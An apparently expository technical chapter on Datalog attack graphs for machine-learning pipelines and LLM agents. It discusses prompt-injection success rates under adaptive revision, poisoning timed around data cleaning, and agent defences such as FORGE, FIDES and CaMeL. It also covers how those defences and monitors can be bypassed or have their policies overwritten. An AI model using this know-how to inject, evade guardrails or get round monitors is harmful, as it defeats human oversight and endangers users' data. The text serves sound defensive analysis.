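In December 2025, Foundjem and colleagues published a threat graph they built largely by having a language model read research papers. They started with 14 well-known papers and ran a search that returned 4,820 articles. GPT-4o extracted attack techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of model development from a random sample of 300 articles. The graph connects nine stages to 55 techniques, and the techniques to 21 vulnerabilities.

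The links in this graph are associations, not logical preconditions. A thick line means two items often occur together in the sources. A thick line between training and data poisoning, for example, would show that researchers often discuss the two together, but not what access an attacker needs to poison the data.

A larger graph adds software flaws, the products they affect and discussions on GitHub. Some of its links are factual, such as those between a flaw and the products listed for it in the US National Vulnerability Database. Others are based on similarity, and connect a flaw to an attack technique if the wording of their descriptions scores above 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical.

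A neural network passes information along the links to predict how severe each flaw is. Foundjem and colleagues describe this as "probabilistic and learned, not symbolic deduction". One of the chains behind its predictions leads from an exposed interface to query access and then to model extraction. The chain doesn't specify whose interface is exposed or whether the model is vulnerable to extraction, although it resembles an attack path. Removing a link only changes the input to the network's calculation, and the predicted severity may rise or fall, whereas removing any precondition of a rule in a logical attack graph disables that rule.

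The predictions seem useful for deciding which problems to look at first. In a two-week trial with 16 security analysts, sorting 412 incidents by predicted severity reduced the average time before someone acted from 37 minutes to 28. The predictions also had a rank correlation of 0.63 with CVSS severity scores, but this is weaker evidence because the network was trained on a risk score calculated from CVSS values.

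Analysts should check the mined material before turning it into facts. Foundjem and colleagues describe the flaw CVE-2024-3099 in three incompatible ways. In their most detailed account, it lets two models share a name in MLflow, a tool for managing models, so a later job may load the wrong one. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same number for an attack on web traffic and for a way of evading a text filter with synonyms. An analyst who imported all three descriptions would record three attacks for one flaw.

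The graph is most useful to rule writers as a list of techniques to compare with existing rules, but they need to get the preconditions elsewhere. Foundjem and colleagues introduce a notation in which a goal follows from a list of premises, much as in a Datalog rule, but they use it to define threats in general, not to build the graph. In a 2026 preprint cited by Stevanovic and Wachter, Hou and colleagues come closer to what MulVAL needs, because they convert written reports about attackers' methods into Datalog-style rules and derive attack chains from those rules.

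## What a derived attack path shows

A derived attack path shows that the attacker can reach the goal if every primitive fact on the path is true and every rule's preconditions are enough for its conclusion. Direct evasion of the example company's model, for instance, rests on seven primitive facts and three rule applications. The engine guarantees only that the goal follows from those ten premises.

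The argument also relies on monotonicity, because each capability must still be available when the attacker needs it. A *false path* is one that the engine derives but an attacker couldn't carry out, so at least one of these conditions must fail for it.

Doubts about individual premises add up. An analyst who is 95% sure of each of ten independent premises should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Bitton and colleagues write that attack graphs enable a "very accurate and concrete risk assessment". A path is concrete because it names particular machines, files and flaws, but its accuracy depends on the premises.

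### Success that depends on the number of attempts

If a flaw is present and the attacker can reach it, a reliable remote exploit works nearly every time, so the conditions in the rule for remote exploits are often nearly sufficient for success. An attack on a learned model works on some inputs and fails on others, so a yes-or-no rule leaves out the attack's success rate.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that rate can change. It tested seven language models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks in which a web page contained a malicious instruction. Without revision, the instructions succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks. An attacking program then revised each failed instruction in response to the agent's behaviour, up to a total of 64 attempts. The success rate rose to about 31% against the most resistant model and 95% against the least resistant. With a threshold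 of 10%, an analyst would record the vulnerability for none of the seven models after one attempt and for all of them after 64.

The success rate for a single attempt was also a poor guide to the rate after attacks were revised. Claude Sonnet 5 followed more of the unaltered instructions than Kimi K2 did (about 2% versus 0.6%), but after revision it was the most resistant model and Kimi K2 the least. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer (about 41%) than when the agent had to change something in the application (8%).

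Extra attempts help an attacker less than the average success rate suggests, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), but only 13 did. In a similar test of computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14.

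The fraudster's 86% chance of getting a payment past `scorer` in ten attempts depends on the same assumption of independence. If altered versions of some payments always get through and altered versions of all others never do, ten attempts with the same payment are no better than one.

The success rate also depends on the model version and its safeguards. In the coding test, 7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against the later Opus 5. Adding probes that inspect tool-call results before the model acts on them reduced the Opus 5 rate to 0.18%. A vulnerability fact therefore needs to specify the model version, the safeguards and the attacker's aim, as well as the query limit and the permitted changes. The path then supports a narrower conclusion, for example that the attack succeeds on at least 10% of inputs within 64 attempts.

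Both tests favored the attacker. Chen and colleagues' program received an analysis of why each attempt had failed, which someone who plants text on a web page would rarely get. The test environment also returned to its starting state before every attempt, so a failure had no consequences for the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

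### When the attacker loses a capability

*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) takes the usual view that the monotonicity assumption is "not always applicable" but reasonable in most cases. The paper is about privileges on ordinary networks, where an attacker who becomes an administrator tends to remain one. In a machine-learning pipeline, there are more ways for attackers to lose what they have gained, because services limit queries, jobs clean data and training replaces the model.

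Suppose direct evasion of `scorer` needs 800 queries and the company blocks each account after 200. If the analyst enters `full` query access, the engine derives a false path. Entering `limited` removes that path, but the engine can still derive a false one when two attacks share the same allowance. An attacker might need 150 queries to extract a copy of the model and another 100 to refine an input against the original. The engine allows both steps because each fits within the limit, although together they need 250 queries.

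A state-based model checker can represent the query allowance as a counter that goes down by one with each query. This multiplies the number of possible states by up to 201, one for each value from 0 to 200. Separate counters for four accounts have 201⁴ (about 1.6 billion) combinations. If the accounts are interchangeable, the analyst can track their total instead, which has only 801 possible values.

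Four accounts are also the minimum for direct evasion here. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019) uses a model checker to find such minimal attackers, who can break a security requirement but could not do so with only some of their capabilities. The method relies on the principle that a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one's strategy. The paper also calls this monotonicity, but it is a much safer assumption than MulVAL's because it remains true even when queries run out during the attack.

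The number of attempts an attack needs is uncertain. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a prompt-injection challenge in which teams tried to get past several kinds of detector. Teams that succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, at about 426 and 948. A company that limited attempts to just below the average could still face many attackers who needed far fewer.

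**Poisoned data removed before training.** Suppose a cleaning job removes every altered record at minute 55 of each hour, and training starts on the hour. MulVAL's facts have no times, so once the attacker can change the training set, the engine treats the poisoning as possible. Temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, can ask the more precise question:

EF (poisoned ∧ trainingStarts)

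EF means that some possible sequence of events leads to a moment when the statement in brackets is true. A model checker can test such a formula in time roughly proportional to the size of the model, but the model can be large. A model that tracks the minute of the hour and whether each of three datasets contains poisoned records has 60 × 2³ = 480 states. With 20 datasets, it has about 63 million.

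In this example, the model checker would show that the attack works, because an attacker can write the records at minute 57. An analyst would therefore be wrong to delete the path because of the cleaning job. The path is false only if the company cleans a frozen copy of the data and trains on that copy.

If the cleaning times are fixed in advance, Datalog can represent them too:

```
poisonedAt(P, Data, Next) :-
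    poisonedAt(P, Data, Time),
    follows(Time, Next),
    not cleanedAt(Data, Next).
```

Records stay poisoned from one minute to the next unless the timetable contains a cleaning. The "not" is safe, as in the query for unchecked agent paths, because no rule changes the facts it negates. Using 60 time points produces at most 60 times as many facts about poisoning, and deriving them takes far less computation than tracking every combination of datasets.

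A derived attack path can be false if the defender revokes access after detecting the attack. Suppose breaking into the web server sets off an alarm, and the company disconnects the server ten minutes later. An attacker who needs an hour to find and alter the training set can't complete the poisoning path. A timetable can't represent this, because the loss of access depends on what the attacker does.

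An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and each action can delete facts as well as add them. For example, disconnecting a compromised server deletes the fact that the attacker controls it. MulVAL in effect solves the same problem but ignores all deletions, which planning researchers call the delete relaxation. Checking whether a plan exists takes polynomial time under this relaxation. Allowing deletions makes the problem PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

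The model also has to make the defender's action mandatory. An ordinary planner chooses every action itself, so it would leave out the disconnection and return the false path. The analyst has to either make the disconnection happen automatically after ten minutes or treat the company as an opponent and require a plan that works whatever the company does. Wachter's survey has a separate category for models that include both attacker and defender.

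Revoking access doesn't undo everything the attacker has already done. Altered records stay in the training set until someone removes them, and the attacker still has any model they stole. If the attacker needs only five minutes for the SQL injection, the alarm comes too late and the attack path works in practice.

An analyst can still run MulVAL first, then use the slower state-based method only on the part of the graph that leads to the goal. This works if MulVAL's rules match the actions in the state-based model and require nothing to be false. The Datalog rules keep all the capabilities from earlier steps, so they derive every capability the attacker can gain in the state-based model, and ignoring losses can only add paths. *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis* prefers graph queries to state-machine verification because agent systems change so often. That is a reasonable default, but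 a company that relies on query limits or quick revocation as its main defence should use the slower method to check the paths that those measures are supposed to stop.

### What attackers and agents choose to do

Attackers might not use a path even if it is real. The fraudster who could poison the model through the web server may find it easier to try stolen card numbers at a different company, just as cropping and blurring were enough for the phishing sites in the NIST report. The engine has no facts about what attackers want, what they are paid or how much risk they accept. Path scores are meant to supply some of this information, but they mostly measure how difficult the steps are.

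A language-model agent may also never take a path that its program permits. The trip planner's research agent might work for months without opening an attacker's page. Logs of its normal behaviour would then contain no sign of the path, but they would be weak evidence of safety, because an injected instruction can lead the agent to do something it would otherwise never do.

### Checking a path premise by premise

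The best argument for the logical method is that people can check its results. A derived path lists every fact and rule it uses, whereas a severity score of 7.9 gives an engineer no specific claim to dispute. One false premise is enough to dismiss the path, so testers can begin with the premises that are easy to check or most doubtful instead of attempting the whole attack.

For the poisoning path, the company could use a harmless marked record:

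| Premise | Test |
|---|---|
| The web server can reach the feature store | Try to open a connection to port 3306 from the web server |
| The SQL injection allows changes to the training set | Use it to insert the marked record in a test copy of the store |
| Changes last until training | Check whether the marked record is in the data that the next test run reads |
| A few altered records are enough | Retrain a copy of the model with poisoned records |
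| The attacker can submit the chosen payment | Send it to the copy through the same interface that customers use |

The third test checks monotonicity directly. If a cleaning job removes the marked record, that may make the path false, and the testers can try again with a record inserted just before training.

Each test has to match its premise. For example, a language model that recognises malicious instructions may still follow them. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction during a task, the same model had identified the page containing it as an attack when asked separately. A good result in a detection test therefore doesn't justify deleting the attack path.

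If every test succeeds, the company has much stronger evidence than the graph alone provides. If a test fails, the analyst should correct the fact or rule and run the engine again, because the same mistake may have produced other false paths.

### Choosing what to fix

The graph can also help a company choose repairs. A *cut* is a set of facts whose removal leaves no path to the goal. It is minimal if every fact in it is necessary.

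Removing the firewall's permission between the web server and the feature store looked like the best way to stop poisoning when there were only the two original paths. Two additions make the choice harder. One is a technique that Bitton and colleagues describe but leave out of their demonstration. The attacker trains a surrogate on similar data, finds an altered payment that fools it, and submits that payment to the real model. This attack needs very few queries to the real model. The other addition is an invented flaw in the prediction service's software that lets an attacker run code there and reach the feature store.

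With white-box attacks still left out, there are now four paths to `evasionAttack`: direct evasion, surrogate evasion, poisoning through the web server and poisoning through the prediction service. The company can't remove the attacker's knowledge or surrogate data, but it could try to change these facts:

| Fact removed | Paths broken | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Internet may reach port 8080 of the prediction service | All | 4 |
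| Model has a transferability vulnerability | Surrogate evasion and both poisoning paths | 3 |
| Feature store has an SQL injection flaw | Both poisoning paths | 2 |
| Company retrains the model continuously | Both poisoning paths | 2 |
| Customers have full query access | Direct evasion | 1 |
| Model has an evasion vulnerability | Direct evasion | 1 |
| Web server has a flaw | Poisoning through the web server | 1 |
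| Web server may reach the feature store | Poisoning through the web server | 1 |
| Prediction service has a flaw | Poisoning through the prediction service | 1 |
| Prediction service may reach the feature store | Poisoning through the prediction service | 1 |

Closing port 8080 is a cut by itself, but it also closes the service. If the port stays open, surrogate evasion depends on only one other fact in the table, the transferability vulnerability, so every other cut must include it. Removing that vulnerability also stops both kinds of poisoning. That leaves direct evasion, which the company can stop by limiting queries or removing the evasion vulnerability. The three minimal cuts are therefore the port alone, transferability with full query access, and transferability with the evasion vulnerability.

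No patch removes transferability, however, so the company may be able to lower the success rate of attacks that rely on it but can't count on eliminating them. The best improvement it can be certain of is to repair the SQL injection, which breaks two paths, and limit queries, which breaks a third. The limit must apply across all accounts, or an attacker can get around it by opening four accounts. Surrogate evasion would remain possible, so the company most needs to measure that attack's success rate.

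The number of attack paths a repair breaks is only a rough guide to its value. A second open port on the web server would double the count for the server's patch, and many paths in an automatically built graph may be irrelevant. Cuts are less sensitive to duplicate paths, because a repair that breaks both copies still counts as one repair.

A program can test all 1,024 combinations of the ten facts in the table by running the engine on each. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra fact, and finding the smallest cut is NP-hard in general. It is much easier to find a minimal cut, meaning one in which every change is necessary. The analyst removes all the facts the company could afford to change and runs the engine. If the engine still derives the goal, no affordable cut exists. Otherwise, the analyst puts the facts back one at a time, starting with the most expensive to change,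 and removes a fact again only if restoring it lets the engine derive the goal. Thirty candidate facts need at most 31 runs. The resulting cut may not be the smallest or cheapest.

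## What it shows when no attack path is found

Suppose the engine finishes running on the example company's facts without deriving `evasionAttack`. The company would like to infer that nobody can make its fraud detector misjudge a payment. This claim is much broader than the claim that a particular attack path exists, because it concerns every possible attack. It is also harder to check, because testers don't have the list of facts and rules that a derived path would give them to start from.

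A *missed path* is an attack that someone could carry out but that the engine doesn't derive. The engine misses none if five premises hold:

1. The facts are true.
2. No relevant fact is missing.
3. The rules cover every technique an attacker could use.
4. No rule demands more than the attack needs.
5. The engine derives everything that follows.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps in the attack. The first step uses only conditions that exist at the start. The facts include all of these conditions, and some rule covers the step without requiring anything else, so the engine derives the step's result. The second step uses only the starting conditions and the first step's result, so the engine derives its result too, and the same argument applies to each later step until the attack reaches its goal. If a fact or rule needed for any step is missing, the engine can miss the whole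 attack.

Monotonicity does no harm here, because ignoring the capabilities an attacker loses can only add paths.

### How well each premise holds up

If the rules don't use "not", a false fact can add an attack path but never remove one, because every rule that applied before still applies. An outdated firewall permission therefore can't hide a path. But a false fact often replaces a true one, as when an analyst enters port 80 instead of port 8080, and omitting the true fact can hide a path. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which test environments were less isolated than their staff had assumed. The best defence is to test the limits on what an attacker can do, instead of copying them from a design document.

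A finding of no attack path depends on the model having no missing facts. Programs can collect facts from several sources and compare them, which catches many omissions, but missing facts are a long-standing weakness of attack graphs. Wachter cites a 2005 survey by Lippmann and Ingols that named two open problems: getting the necessary information, and validating models of which machines can reach each other. In 2023, she judged the issues from that survey to be partly unresolved. No source lists undiscovered flaws, but MulVAL partly fills that gap by testing a hypothetical flaw in each program. If the attacker's goal stays out of reach in every test, no single undiscovered flaw of that type is enough for the attack.

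**A missing rule can hide an attack.** A general rule, such as the one for remote exploits, covers flaws that nobody has found yet, but a new kind of attack needs a new rule. Bitton and colleagues accept that users must keep updating the techniques. In their demonstration, both attack paths would disappear if the example company fixed the SQL injection flaw and limited queries. Surrogate evasion would still be possible, but the demonstration has no rule for it. *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis* describes its method as a check for known dangerous patterns, not a proof that no bad states exist. In the test on 54 web tasks, automatically built graphs contained on average only about half of the required kinds of flaw.

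Strict preconditions keep false paths out of the graph, but each of the poisoning rule's ten preconditions can make the engine miss an attack that doesn't need it. For example, the rule requires continuous retraining. If a company retrains by hand every three months, the engine derives no poisoning, even though records planted today will be in the next version's training data.

The analyst can test for this by deleting one precondition at a time and rerunning the engine, which takes ten runs for the poisoning rule. If a path appears, the empty result depends on the deleted precondition, and someone should explain why an attacker needs it. The analyst can also add one plausible fact at a time, such as a new flaw in the feature store, and note which ones produce a path. Together, these tests produce a list of specific assumptions behind the empty result that people can check.

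**A correct engine** is the safest of the five assumptions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that Datalog gives a single result even with a restricted form of "not". Two engines given the same facts and rules should therefore agree, so running a second one is an easy check. Errors are more likely in the input, which an engine may accept without any warning.

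### Which way a forgotten fact errs

Under the closed-world assumption, the engine treats a true fact as false if it is missing from the input. This can hide an attack or raise a false alarm, depending on how the analyst wrote the rule.

ATAG's rules for language-model agents ask for a fact stating that a protection is missing. A reduced version is:

```
exposed(Agent) :-
    readsUntrustedText(Agent),
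    missingGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization).
```

The analyst could instead require proof that the protection exists:

```
exposed(Agent) :-
    readsUntrustedText(Agent),
    not hasGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization).
```

Suppose the analyst forgets about guardrails and enters no facts about them:

| The agent in reality | Rule with `missingGuardrail` | Rule with `not hasGuardrail` |
|---|---|---|
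| Has no guardrail | Missed path | Correct path |
| Has a guardrail | Correctly no path | False path |

The second rule is better because people notice its errors. An engineer who sees a false path will object and point to the guardrail, and the analyst can then add the missing fact. Engineers are much less likely to notice a path that the graph wrongly omits. The second rule can still miss a path if someone wrongly enters `hasGuardrail`, but a reviewer can find that statement and ask for evidence.

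Palumbo and colleagues use the same pattern in FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions while it runs. With the names adapted, one of their rules is:

```
deny(Action) :-
    protectedCall(Action),
    not hasApproval(Action).
```

If the record of an approval goes missing, FORGE blocks a legitimate call, and the user soon finds out.

An analyst can't reverse every precondition in this way. Datalog requires any variable in a negated precondition to also appear in a positive one, so the engine can only check agents that somebody has entered. If a team sets up an agent without telling anyone, neither version of the rule will match it. The analyst needs an inventory from another source, such as the bills for language-model use.

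### Two spellings of the same name

A path can also vanish when every fact is present but two of them name the same thing differently. The facts printed in the ATAG preprint by Gandhi and colleagues have this problem. With some constants shortened, four of the trip planner's facts are:

```
hacl(citySelection, travelResearch, json, output2Input).
externalInteraction(travelRsrch, internet, website, text).
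hacl(travelResearch, itineraryGen, json, output2Input).
outputAgent(itineraryGeneration, text).
```

The engine derives the first step, the prompt injection of the city-selection agent. The next rule requires an agent that receives data from the city-selection agent and contacts the internet. But `travelResearch` receives the data and `travelRsrch` contacts the internet, so the derivation stops after one round. Correcting the mismatched name would let the engine derive only one more step. The last rule requires a link from the research agent to the agent that writes the final answer, but the link leads to `itineraryGen`, while `itineraryGeneration` writes the answer.

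The inconsistent port numbers in Bitton and colleagues' description of the example deployment could do even more damage. An analyst who copied port 80 for the prediction service and port 8080 for the firewall would enter:

```
hacl(internet, predictionService, tcp, 8080).
predictionService(scoring, scorer, api, predictionService, modelServer, tcp, 80, decision).
```

The attacker gains network access to port 8080, but the rule for query access requires access to port 80. Direct evasion and poisoning both require query access, so this one mismatch removes both attack paths. The engine would find no way to attack a model in a network that its designers deliberately made vulnerable.

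Both papers print graphs that contain the full paths, so the researchers' input files were probably consistent. Bitton and colleagues provide theirs as supplementary material, while the ATAG preprint has only a placeholder for the link to its code. The mismatches matter to anyone who copies facts from the text, and to companies whose scanners and configuration files use different names for the same machine.

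Datalog can find many of these errors itself. The following illustrative rules report any agent that receives data but has no language model:

```
knownAgent(Agent) :-
    llmEngine(Agent, Model).

unknownAgent(Agent) :-
    hacl(Previous, Agent, DataType, Channel),
    not knownAgent(Agent).
```

They would report `itineraryGen`, and a matching rule for `externalInteraction` would report `travelRsrch`. Similar rules can report services on ports that nobody is allowed to connect to, and open ports that nothing listens on. A person has to decide whether each report reflects a mistake, because some services are isolated on purpose.

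The analyst can also add a fact that grants the attacker a capability that must lead to the goal. For example, given full query access to `scorer`, the engine should derive direct evasion. In the port example it does, so the derivation fails earlier, between network access and query access. If the engine still found nothing, the problem would be in the evasion rule or the facts about the model.

### Guardrails that stop only some attacks

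The analysis can miss an attack even when its facts about a guardrail are true. ATAG no longer finds a path through the trip planner once the company installs an input sanitiser, even a weak one.

Most guardrails for language models stop only some attacks. Palumbo and colleagues tested two of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some tool outputs contain injected instructions. Without a defence, 25.2% of the attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded. Repeating the user's request after each batch of tool outputs reduced this to 14.1%. Letting a language model choose in advance which tools the task needed reduced it to 4.2%, and using both defences reduced it to 3.1%.

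These rates are probably optimistic, because the injections in this test didn't adapt to the defence. Palumbo and colleagues cite three 2025 studies as evidence that adaptive attackers can get past detectors and defences trained into the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also describes protective prompts and fine-tuning as vulnerable to such attackers.

When a guardrail only lowers an attack path's success rate, the analyst should keep the path in the graph and record the guardrail's effect along with the conditions of the test. The analyst should delete the path only if the guardrail makes a step impossible, as when ordinary software accepts only a city from a fixed list.

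### Limits that don't rely on the model

An empty graph is much more convincing if the analyst assumes that an attacker controls every agent that reads the attacker's text, and if a program outside the model limits what those agents can do. The analyst then doesn't need a rule for every injection technique. The limits also let the analyst replace some assumptions about the agents' behaviour with facts about ordinary software.

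Suppose the email responder's drafter can read confidential messages and write to outsiders. An illustrative rule for leaks through a single agent is:

```
leaks(P, Data) :-
    controls(P, Agent),
    canRead(Agent, Data),
    confidential(Data),
    canWriteOutside(Agent),
    not flowLimited(Agent).
```

The fact `flowLimited(drafter)` means a program blocks any outgoing message that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data. The engine still derives that the attacker controls the drafter, but it no longer derives a leak. This supports a conditional guarantee that no injected email can make the drafter send confidential data to an outsider, provided the program checks every message and correctly tracks what each one depends on. Several systems enforce limits of this kind but differ in how they track what an action depends on.

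CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, separates the plan from the data by using two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a privileged model writes a Python program that determines which tools the agent uses, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted data. Injected text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it could still change a value that the plan uses, such as a recipient's address. To prevent this, CaMeL attaches labels called capabilities to data from untrusted sources and checks them against a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the split between models as protection against control-flow attacks and the capabilities as protection against data-flow attacks.

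**Labelling everything the model reads.** Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, in which the model still plans one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Since nobody can tell which inputs influenced a model's output, the output gets the combined label of all of them:

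ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The sign ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that satisfies the restrictions on every input. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES applies two main policies. An action with serious consequences must not depend on untrusted data, and a message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything it is based on. By themselves, these policies would stop most useful work as soon as the agent opened an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted content in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. To summarise three emails for a colleague, the planning model passes the variable containing them to a second, isolated model, then sends the summary without reading it. An attacker can still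 distort the summary but can't choose a new recipient.

For some tasks, the planner needs information from the untrusted text, such as whether an email's sender wants a meeting. The isolated model can then return only "yes" or "no", and the company can decide that such an answer is too short to carry an injected instruction.

**Datalog rules over the agent's history.** FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, along with the earlier events it may depend on. Its rules for untrusted text resemble the data-lineage rules for training sets:

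```
tainted(Event) :-
    untrustedInput(Event).

tainted(Event) :-
    dependsOn(Event, Earlier),
    tainted(Earlier).

deny(Action) :-
    externalSend(Action),
    tainted(Action),
    hasSecret(Action).
```

A matching pair of rules derives `hasSecret`. Before each action, FORGE runs the engine and blocks the action if it derives `deny`. Extra `dependsOn` facts can only cause unnecessary blocking, but a missing one can let a leak through. A company can instead block every action unless the engine derives `allow`, in which case a missing fact usually stops a legitimate action.

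### What the limits stopped and what they cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with the same GPT-4o agent. In the runs below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool outputs:

| Additional defence | Attacks scored as successful | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
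| Choosing the tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the action. Excluding those, attacks succeed against FORGE's own policy in 0.2% of attacked runs, or about ten of 4,745. The policy reduces the agent's usefulness by 21 percentage points when nobody attacks but only 9 under attack, because attacks also disrupt the unprotected agent.

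FORGE's own policy checks where each argument of an action came from, so an agent that has read untrusted text can still do what the user asked. FIDES's policy forbids consequential actions in that situation. The test that produced the 33.2% used AgentDojo's standard agent instead of the FIDES planner with its hidden variables, so the figure is not a fair measure of FIDES as a whole.

In Costa and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments without any policy. With the policies on, it completed 42% and FIDES completed 50%. Some failures were unavoidable because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy has to prevent if an attacker might have written the file. Other failures came from the model confusing variable names, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised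 FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

In the benchmark, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent without policies, and none succeeded against any agent with policies. But Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels couldn't miss any route those attacks took. A company has to decide which fields to distrust before it knows where attacks will come from. The count of zero also leaves out attacks that changed only the text of an answer, which a manual review excluded. By that standard, the false restaurant recommendation in the trip planner might not count as an attack.

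*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the loss of usefulness from CaMeL should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which suggests that the loss is still noticeable.

Enforcement interferes less with the task when the policy matches it. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. The agents needed approval to read official drug-label data, but when this rule wasn't enforced, they read the data without approval 40 times in 15 trials. FORGE stopped every unauthorised access, and all 15 answers were correct with or without it. In a customer-service test based on an airline's rules, enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, because breaking those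 rules often meant failing the task.

### Conditions and gaps

Palumbo and colleagues name two conditions for FORGE's guarantee. *Complete mediation* means that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect. *Faithful observation* means that the monitor's facts correctly describe events and their dependencies. Code that writes directly to a network connection can bypass FORGE, and tasks that run at the same time inside one function can leave its record incomplete. Both are cases of missing facts, but the problem is smaller and easier to test here because an engineer can list the ways a program sends data, which is impossible for the sentences that might mislead a language model.

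The monitor also enforces the policy it is given, even if that policy is bad. FORGE can use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog, but the translation has no formal guarantee and a person must check it. *SPA* (2026) explains that one uniform rule for all data flows is easier to verify, while detailed policies can express more but are only as reliable as the rule written for each tool. The AgentDojo results show this trade-off between FIDES's policy and FORGE's own.

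Some harms don't involve a forbidden action. In FORGE's test, the attacks that still succeeded affected only the agent's final answer to the user, which the monitor didn't check. FIDES prevents direct flows of confidential data, but an observer may still be able to infer some of it from the agent's choice of tools or from timing. If an agent answers an outsider's email only when a confidential file contains a certain name, a reply reveals that the name is there. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as too restrictive.

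An attacker may also want only to stop the agent from working. A policy that blocks bad actions can't ensure that a good one, such as replying to every customer, eventually happens. *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL has no natural way to express such requirements, and adds temporal logic to express them.

Similar limits can protect stored data. *Environment Steering* (2026) builds on Data Flow Control, a database mechanism that restricts which records may contribute to a result. If a rule needs a language model to judge what a record means, only that judgement is uncertain, and the rest of the check is exact. The example company could require every row in its training set to come from its own payment system. This would keep out records planted through the log collector, but not false patterns a fraudster creates by making real payments. The mechanism doesn't natively represent an agent's run of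 several steps, so it can complement a monitor such as FORGE but not replace it.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the monitor or its policy. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such attacks, but an analyst can bring them back into the threat model with another illustrative rule:

```
leaks(P, Data) :-
    controls(P, Agent),
    canRead(Agent, Data),
    confidential(Data),
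    canWriteOutside(Agent),
    limitedBy(Agent, Policy, Machine),
    accessFile(P, Machine, write, Policy).
```

If a software flaw on the monitor's machine lets the attacker overwrite the policy, the engine derives the leak again, and the graph shows the network attack that made it possible.
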